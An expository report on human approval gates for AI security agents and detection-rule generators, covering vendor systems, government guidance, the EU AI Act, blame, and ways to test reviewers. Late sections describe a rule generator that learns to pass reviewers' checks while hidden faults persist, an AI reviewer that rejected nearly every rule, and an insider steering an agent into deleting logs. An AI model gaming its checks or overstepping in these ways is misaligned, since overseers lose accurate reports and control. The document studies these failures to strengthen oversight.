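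Continuum tries to exploit each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, which gives the approver much stronger evidence than a written description. AWS separates quick, reversible mitigations from lasting fixes. Continuum can apply mitigations, such as a network change that keeps outsiders away from the vulnerable program, within limits the customer sets. Lasting fixes go through the customer's usual process. This division is sensible because a mitigation that works reduces the risk of waiting for the patch, so engineers have more time to review it.

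AWS promises ways to roll back a change only "where feasible", so a customer should find out which mitigations can't be reversed before letting Continuum apply them on its own. AWS also checks a proposed patch with the same system that confirmed the flaw. That check can show that the exploit no longer works, but the patch may still break something else.

Microsoft's system combines evidence from email, user accounts, devices and other sources to work out what an attacker controls. It can then cut off a device or suspend an account. Analysts see a yellow banner showing what has happened, and they decide when to reconnect the device or restore the account. They can reverse an action from a list of past responses.

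Microsoft's case for acting first depends on its claim that at least 99% of these containment decisions are correct. Suppose the system proposes isolating the server that takes a shop's orders. Isolating it by mistake would cost the shop $20,000 an hour for two hours, and each hour of delay would cost $5,000 on average. The review would cost $20, and the analyst would catch 60% of mistakes. The figures for the laptop are based on an assumed cost of $100 in lost work per mistake.

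| What the system isolates | Chance of a mistake | Average loss approval prevents | How quickly an analyst must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order server | 10% | $2,400 | Within about 29 minutes |
| Order server | 1% | $240 | Within about 3 minutes |
| Employee's laptop | 10% | $6 | Approval never pays |

On these figures, the company should isolate laptops automatically. For the server, the choice to wait for approval depends on the automated system's error rate and on whether an analyst is available. Waiting could be worthwhile during the day but not at night, when nobody is on duty.

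The 99% figure needs more support before a company relies on it for an important server. Microsoft decides which detections were correct partly with its own machine-learning models, which could miss the same errors as the detector and so inflate the figure. The figure is also an average over many kinds of device, so it may not hold for order servers. Even when a detection is correct, isolation may not be the best response, since the shop might lose less by blocking only the attacker's connection. Microsoft uses narrower blocks for some critical devices to limit disruption.

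According to Microsoft, attack disruption acts without approval even on devices set to "Semi" automation, though customers might expect that setting to require an analyst to approve each isolation. To prevent this, the customer has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages for all but a few devices. Microsoft also warns that a company's other software might interfere. For example, a program that keeps every current employee's account working could restore an account the attacker is still using.

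### Fast attacks and harmful responses

The main argument for acting without approval is that attackers won't wait for it. AWS's *Agentic security* argues that defenders must contain some threats immediately and leave others to human judgement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that attackers are using AI to find targets, develop tools and launch attacks at scale. An intruder who controls one laptop may reach a file server before an analyst has read the first alert, and even a good decision an hour later may then prevent very little of the damage.

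This argument is strongest for containing a single device or account. It does not show how much harm an hour's delay causes in other cases, and neither AWS nor Microsoft gives a measurement. Both sell automated security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise speed.

The main argument for approval is that a wrong defensive action can do as much damage as an attack. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began during urgent work to protect customers against React2Shell. One step in that work, turning off an internal test tool, could have waited. During an urgent response, a team can easily treat every step as urgent.

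The two arguments often concern different actions. Quickly isolating one laptop limits an intruder's movement, and a mistake affects only one employee. Sending a new firewall setting to every server within seconds can protect many customers, but it can also cut them all off. A company can automate the first action and require approval for the second, unless the attack is causing more damage than the setting plausibly could.

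Companies may also misjudge the balance because the harm from a late approval is harder to see than the harm from a defensive action. Staff can usually trace an outage to the action that took a website offline, but the extra damage from a late approval looks like part of the attack. A SOC could estimate the damage caused by delay by recording when it first had enough evidence to act and what the intruder did between then and the SOC's response.

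### What governments advise

The most detailed government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It covers AI agents in general, mainly those built on large language models, and it is guidance rather than law.

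The agencies recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, an overconfident agent could skip review when it is most needed. They recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as resetting systems, opening outbound network connections or deleting critical records. For the highest-stakes actions, they recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents.

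One of their examples shows why a team should require approval for individual actions rather than whole tasks. An organisation gives an AI agent broad permission to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. If deleting logs required approval, the agent could install the patch immediately while a person considered the deletion.

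The agencies recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which ones need approval. These correspond roughly to p and L in the decision rule, but the list omits the harm that delay can cause. A delay may only be inconvenient when an agent handles purchases, but it may let an attack spread when the agent responds to intrusions. A security team that followed the list alone could easily require approval for the wrong actions.

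The agencies also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that isolates important servers, even with human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in July, after AI models in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It called AI agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, and recommended human approval for high-impact actions and the ability to reverse an agent's actions where necessary.

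In a standard for AI agents in government, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) also recommends different levels of oversight for different uses. It argues that human oversight maintains accountability for outcomes. It wants agencies to be able to shut an agent down and restore the last known safe state, which remains useful when approval fails.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST was inviting organisations in finance, health care and education to discuss the difficulties of using AI agents. It had also released a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they can access. NIST's standards are voluntary, but an article in the National Law Review predicts that the market will come to expect them. The article also raises the question of whether the user, the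 organisation that deploys an agent or the company that built its model should answer for the agent's actions, which none of this work had settled.

### Does the EU AI Act require a gate?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

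The law does not generally require a person to approve every action. An AI system that acts alone while a trained person monitors it could comply, if that oversight suits the level of risk. The law is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it.

Most security tools probably fall outside Article 14. The high-risk list in Annex III includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under recital 55, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. A detection rule generator at a water company would therefore normally be exempt from the high-risk duties.

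The word "solely" limits the exemption. A product that detects intruders and also triggers the emergency shutdown of a pump could still qualify as a safety component. Annex III separately covers some AI systems used to manage workers, so a tool that monitors employees' behaviour might be high-risk on that ground. Recital 55 may therefore not exempt a company that uses security software to evaluate its staff.

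The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Even once the duties apply, the law is unlikely to settle where most security teams should put their approval gates.

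### Who answers when an approved action fails?

Di Filippo and colleagues asked survey participants whether the model, the system's designer or the human reviewer would be responsible if an expert accepted a machine-written rule that then missed an attack. Most chose the reviewer. One replied, "all of the above, but in practice the human reviewer".

The question left out the reviewer's employer, which decides how many rules each person reviews and what tests they can run. It was also about a missed attack, and participants might have answered differently about a rule that took a customer's website offline. The answers show whom most of these ten people would hold responsible, but not whether that would be fair.

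In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it often takes the blame despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because an indicator light showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. Many early accounts of the accident emphasised the operators' mistakes. Better training might have helped them, but the control panel's designers had also given them misleading information.

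Reviewers can still deserve blame under Elish's argument. If an engineer knew that attackers sometimes go up only one folder, had time to read RuleForge's rule for the Jira flaw and approved it anyway, they could fairly share responsibility for a missed intrusion. CrowdStrike's fault was different because a reviewer would have had to check code outside the rules to find it. Blaming a person who had read and approved those rules would have hidden the weakness in the company's tests.

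A manager who expects an engineer to review 22 rules a day shares responsibility for faults the engineer had no time to find. Responsibility also becomes less clear when the system changes how people work. One of the most experienced survey participants thought the reviewer would ultimately be responsible, but added that the system might, over time, influence how reviewers approach detection.

Holding reviewers responsible might make them more careful, but the earlier experiment with pilots gives little support for this. Reviewers who fear blame might also reject more good changes, a harm that the basic decision rule leaves out.

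The May guidance recommends that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors, but it does not specify who should bear it. It also warns that when several agents contribute to a decision, it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake. AWS's pipeline software records each approval and the reviewer's identity. This record is useful, but if it contains little else, the reviewer becomes the easiest person to blame.

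A fuller approval record would include the evidence the reviewer saw, how much time they had, and who chose the automated checks. After a failure, the team could give the same material to other qualified reviewers without telling them what had happened. If most of them also approved the change, the team should look for the cause in the tests, the workload or the design of the gate.

When an automated action needs no approval, no reviewer is responsible for it. A company that lets software isolate its order server without approval should name the person who authorised that policy and make sure they can change it.

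## What should surround an approval gate, and how can the gate be tested?

A reviewer's time is best spent on faults that automated checks can't find. Software can check in seconds whether a rule is valid, and replaying last month's traffic reveals more about false positives than an hour of reading. A knowledgeable person is usually better at noticing that a rule targets the wrong thing, or that an attacker could easily avoid it.

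### A check for each kind of fault

| Check | Faults it is best placed to find | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and loading checks | Invalid rules, unknown field names, rules the software can't load | Seconds of computing time | Valid rules with the wrong meaning |
| Replay of known attacks | Rules that miss the attack they target, or stop catching it after a repair | An up-to-date library of recorded attacks | Variants that the library lacks |
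| Historical traffic | Patterns that match ordinary requests, and overlap with existing rules | Storage, computing time and access to private data | Activity that begins later |
| Human reading | Wrong targets, misleading alert messages, variants an engineer can imagine | From 20 minutes to several hours per rule | Faults that depend on traffic or on other software |
| Log-only mode | False positives in today's traffic | Days in which the rule blocks nothing | The effects of blocking; it can't prevent overload, because the rule still runs |
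| Staged rollout | Crashes, overload and harm to users | Later protection for most systems | Faults that need a rare configuration |
| Monitoring with automatic rollback | Sudden failures after release | Careful choice of alarms, and some good rules withdrawn | Missed attacks, and damage that outlasts the rule |
| Expiry dates | Rules for software or attacks no longer in use | Renewal work | Anything that goes wrong before the date |

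Cheap checks should come first. Mitiga's *Automated Detection Engineering* (2026) describes FORGE, the security company's system in which AI agents draft detection rules for cloud services. Some draft rules passed an AI review but failed to load when Mitiga tried them on real data. The company now confirms that a rule loads before spending money on larger tests.

FORGE then runs each surviving rule on stored activity from several customers. The rule has to match something, but not so often that it floods the analysts. This test rejects rules that depend on events no customer's logs contain, but it could also reject a sound rule for an attack that nobody has yet tried on those customers. Mitiga plans to fix this by safely carrying out the attack before testing the rule.

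The size of a rollout's first stage affects which faults it can reveal. If one computer in 500 has the configuration that makes an update crash, a first stage of 100 computers has an 18% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500 computers. A small group of varied computers may therefore be more useful than a larger group of identical ones.

Expiry dates prompt a review of old rules. A lack of matches is a poor reason to delete a rule, so on the expiry date, software could replay the stored attack and check whether the company still runs the vulnerable product. It could then send only the doubtful cases to a person. If a team approved 1,000 rules a year and each lasted two years, renewing them all by hand could add 1,000 reviews a year from the third year onwards. A team can also demote a noisy rule instead of deleting it. The SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* classed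 about 9,000 of its 290,000 rules as informational, and used the noisiest only to hunt for threats or to support investigations started by other alerts.

### What the approver should see

An approver needs evidence of how a rule behaves as well as its text. For RuleForge's Jira rule, a useful file would contain:

- **The vulnerability.** The official record should sit beside the template, so that the template's mistaken claim about script injection stands out.
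- **The rule.** The file should show how the rule differs from similar rules already running, and how many other drafts it beat.
- **Matched and unmatched examples.** A list of attacks that the rule missed could include the request that goes up only one folder.
- **Measured false positives.** The file should give the count, the number of harmless requests tested and the dates, because a rate of 0% means little without the sample size.
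- **The judge model's objections.** Each should come with a request that demonstrates the problem.
- **The rollback plan.** It should name who can withdraw the rule, how long withdrawal takes, which measurement triggers it, and what damage it would not repair.

The demonstrations matter because models raise many false objections. AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports a test of 12 models on code that was either vulnerable or only looked vulnerable. When AWS asked whether the code was vulnerable, the models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. When AWS asked for proof that an attack would work, false alarms fell by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models missed 7% to 44% of the real flaws. AWS had discarded any sample that models found easy, so error rates on everyday code are probably lower. In RuleForge's small comparison with experts, its judge made the opposite mistake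 of being too confident in the rules, so a team has to measure its own judge's errors.

Mitiga had a similar problem with an AI reviewer that looked for ways to break each rule. The reviewer rejected almost everything, because nearly every useful rule has some risk of false positives. Mitiga rebuilt it to estimate the risk, suggest a specific improvement and pass most rules on with a caveat for the human reviewer.

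The file should put the raw evidence before the model's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts in AI-written answers relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. Neither study involved detection rules, but both suggest that a model's opinion helps reviewers least when the model is wrong, which is when they most need help.

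### Amazon runs the attack first

Amazon already does what Mitiga plans. Its Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA) system attacks test computers and checks whether Amazon's detection rules flag the attacks. According to Amazon's account, *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats*, engineers built the first version in 48 hours at an internal hackathon in August 2024, and it found a loophole in a detection rule and wrote a better rule.

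ZenML's *AI-Powered Autonomous Threat Analysis for Cybersecurity at Scale*, which summarises Amazon's article, describes the process:

1. Attacking agents run real commands on isolated computers that imitate Amazon's production systems. If a command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again, usually succeeding within three attempts.
2. The computers record the activity in ordinary logs, with the time and the name of the machine.
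3. Defending agents search those logs to see whether the existing rules caught the attack.
4. If a rule missed it, the defending agents write an improved version and test it.
5. A security professional decides whether the improved rule goes into production.

The cycle takes about four hours, whereas manual testing used to take weeks. The logs must show that an attack worked, so the approver doesn't have to rely on an agent's written description. The test also runs the rule on data in the format the system actually records, so it can reveal a wrong field name or an encoded slash that the rule fails to recognise.

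Amazon's main example is the reverse shell, a program that connects from a compromised computer back to the attacker, who can then run commands on that computer. ATA's agents produced and ran 37 variations in Python. Amazon tested an improved rule on 64 generated variants and one hour of audit data from its production systems. It reported precision and recall of 1.00, meaning that the rule caught all 64 variants and presumably matched nothing harmless in that hour.

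Both results are weaker than they sound. Even if the 64 variants were a random sample of real reverse shells, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. They weren't a random sample, because Amazon's agents generated them. A model may produce 64 versions of a few basic ideas and omit the one an experienced intruder prefers. If the defending agents had also used some of the variants to improve the rule, those variants would not be a valid test of it.

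An hour without a false alarm is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three an hour, or 72 a day. At that rate, if a company suffered one real reverse shell a week, about 0.2% of its alerts would be real. The hour may also not have included the nightly backups and monthly maintenance scripts that tend to look like attacks.

ATA shows that a rule catches particular attacks in logs like Amazon's own. To find out whether it catches others, Amazon would need variants from a source that had no part in writing the rule, such as human testers, records of real intrusions or a model from another company. Amazon would also need to know how closely the test computers resemble the real ones. More variants from the same agents won't make the test independent, even though, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), ATA can try out more than 200 techniques in 90 minutes.

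### Sublime withholds the expert's rule

A company can also compare an AI agent's rule with one an expert has already written for the same kind of attack. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison at Sublime Security, an email security company. Its agent, ADÉ, writes rules that a person reviews before release.

The team removed one expert rule at a time from ADÉ's reference material. It then gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked for a new rule. It ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime over 14 days, with labels from human experts. The score for each rule combined its precision with how much it added to the other rules:

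score = ½ × (true positives ÷ all matches + unique true positives ÷ all matches)

A unique true positive is a malicious email that no other rule caught. The table adds up or averages the published results for 11 pairs of rules. An email that two rules caught counts twice in the totals.

| Result | Experts' rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 3,345 | 740 |
| False positives | 66 | 16 |
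| Overall precision | 98% | 98% |
| Unique true positives | 2,428 | 588 |
| Average score | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average brittleness, from 0 to 100 | 69 | 69 |

ADÉ nearly matched the experts on the average score while catching less than a quarter as many malicious emails, because the score does not measure recall. For fake voicemail notifications, ADÉ's rule caught six malicious emails and the expert's caught 304. ADÉ's rule still scored higher, 0.92 to 0.83, because all six of its matches were correct and the expert's rule had 40 false positives.

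The largest gap was on fraudulent emails whose replies go to a different address. The expert's rule, which had been withheld, caught 1,557 of them, and ADÉ's caught 35. A reviewer who saw only ADÉ's rule, with 35 correct matches and no errors, would have had little reason to reject it. Whenever a candidate rule resembles an older one, a team could show its approvers the results of both.

ADÉ wrote one rule broader than the expert's, for emails that impersonate the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It caught 116 malicious emails, compared with 33 for the expert's rule, but it also produced all 16 of ADÉ's false positives.

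The brittleness score estimates how easily an attacker could get past a rule. It penalises exact matches on details such as addresses and rewards conditions on behaviour, such as whether the sender is new to the company. But the score is based only on the rule's text, and all 22 rules scored between about 60 and 72. One ADÉ rule for detecting harmful scripts in attached images also requires the attachment to contain the recipient's email address, so an attacker could avoid it by leaving the address out. Bertiger and colleagues plan to add tests with altered attacks, which should catch this kind of gap.

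Model use cost between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule, and ADÉ needed one to three attempts to write a valid rule. The comparison put ADÉ at a disadvantage because it worked from a single email, while the experts had drawn on a large collection. But Sublime publishes its rules, so the underlying model could have seen a "withheld" rule in training, which may have made the test too easy. The paper also lists 18 withheld rules but gives results for only 11. People submit emails for analysis because they look suspicious, so precision could be lower in an ordinary inbox. Sublime uses these rules to select emails for further checks, not to block them.

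Testing against withheld rules measures only the finished rule. Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark also scores an agent at each earlier stage of turning a threat report into a working rule. This should make it easier to tell whether a bad rule came from a misread report or a badly written condition.

### Planting known faults

These tests check the rules, but a team also needs to know how well its reviewers catch faulty ones. One way to find out is to take rules that have worked well, introduce one fault into each, and mix them with the real candidates. The fault might be a wrong port or an "or" where the rule needs "and". Reviewers should know that the team does this, but not which rules it has altered. The deployment software must recognise a planted rule and stop it even if the reviewer approves it.

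A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer names the planted fault, because the reviewer may have found a different problem, as some did in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. The team should also submit some good rules unaltered, since a reviewer who rejects every rule would also reject every faulty one.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults, their estimated catch rate is 70%. A standard formula gives the 95% interval around a proportion p from a sample of n:

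interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.7, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. That is narrow enough to tell a working gate from a useless one, but too wide to detect a modest decline from one quarter to the next. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either way takes about 320 planted faults. If the 50 faults are split evenly among five kinds, catching seven of the ten faults of one kind gives an interval of about 40% to 89%.

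The planted faults must also be rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see. If a team planted 50 faults among 200 rules, its reviewers would probably catch a larger share than usual. With one planted fault for every 50 rules, a test with 50 faults takes 2,500 reviews. A team of nine who each review 22 rules a day would need about 13 working days, and about 17 hours of their time would go to the planted rules.

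Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 30% of subtle ones. If two-thirds of the planted faults are obvious, the overall catch rate is 70%:

catch rate = (⅔ × 90%) + (⅓ × 30%) = 70%

If only a fifth of the real faults are obvious, the same reviewers catch 42% of all real faults. A person who alters a good rule by hand may leave something that looks out of place, whereas the mistakes of a model that writes rules usually fit in with the rest of the rule. Better test cases are rules that looked sound but failed the traffic test, and rules that the team approved and later had to withdraw. These still include only faults that have been discovered, so the test can't measure how reviewers handle faults that everyone has missed so far.

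### Second readers and later failures

The team can also have a second person review a random sample of rules without seeing the first person's decision. The sample should include rejected rules as well as approved ones. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 faulty rules, the second finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 12 of the 16 that the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. If the two work independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the total number of faulty rules is about:

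20 × 16 ÷ 12 ≈ 27

Together they found 24, so about three got past both. The real number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one reader to find tends to be hard for the other. The calculation also leaves out faults that are invisible in the text, since both readers will miss them.

Two reviewers will also disagree about whether a rule is faulty. When AWS labelled its code samples, it used several reviewers who could not see one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label, and sent disputes to further review. If a dispute remained, AWS removed the sample from scoring instead of correcting the label. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs undisputed answers. A team measuring its own gate should keep the disputed rules and test them on real traffic, because a reviewer's judgement matters most for these rules.

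Later failures are evidence of real faults that reviewers missed, if the team can trace each failure to the approved version of the rule and the file the reviewer saw. Suppose reviewers rejected 21 rules that tests confirmed as faulty, and nine approved rules later failed. The catch rate is then at most 21 ÷ 30, or 70%. It may be much lower, because many missed attacks never come to light. To check for wrong rejections, the team can run some rejected rules in log-only mode and see whether the objections were justified.

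### When the generator learns from reviewers

A reviewer's correction can improve later rules as well as the one under review. Garg and colleagues feed engineers' comments back into RuleForge's generation process. Mitiga keeps a log of lessons about each supplier's products and uses it the next time FORGE writes rules for those products. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a system that reduces up to 250 billion events a day to a handful of tickets. Its precision generally improved as it learned from experts' answers. But experts can correct only what they see, so a team that also wants better recall should show them some of the events the system discarded.

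Corrections are most useful when written as tests. Suppose an engineer notices that the Jira rule misses requests that go up one folder. A comment to "make the rule broader" might lead the model to loosen the wrong condition. If the team instead adds such a request to the tests for every path traversal rule, software can check each rule for the same gap.

A generator that learns from reviewers mainly learns to avoid the faults they notice. Suppose it produces 100 rules with visible faults and 100 with hidden faults, and reviewers catch 90% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones. The team then uses the reviewers' comments to remove nine-tenths of the visible faults.

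| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with visible faults | 100 | 10 |
| Rules with hidden faults | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty rules rejected | 100 | 19 |
| Faulty rules approved | 100 | 91 |

Rejections of faulty rules fall by 81%, but the number of faulty rules in production falls by only 9%. The reviewers' overall catch rate drops from 50% to 17%, although their ability has not changed. If the changes that please reviewers also create hidden faults, for example by making every rule narrower, more faulty rules could reach production while the approval rate rises.

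This can happen without any intent to deceive, whenever a system keeps revising its work until a particular check accepts it. Mitiga's largest gain in quality came from having a model repair rejected rules instead of discarding them, but each repair is also another chance to get past the same reviewers. People adapt to visible checks too. In Teuwen and colleagues' workshops, participants could revise and resubmit rules as often as they liked against a few visible tests, and many of the rules did not generalize well to the attacks in the hidden tests.

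A team can use the same method on its generator by keeping some recorded attacks, harmless traffic and planted faults out of everything the generator learns from. If results improve on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, the generator is learning to satisfy the checks. The team needs to replace the hidden tests from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting the generator in response to the results will eventually tune it to those tests too. The team should also feed back what happens after release, including false positives that analysts report and attacks that investigators find by other means, so that the generator doesn't learn only from reviewers' comments.
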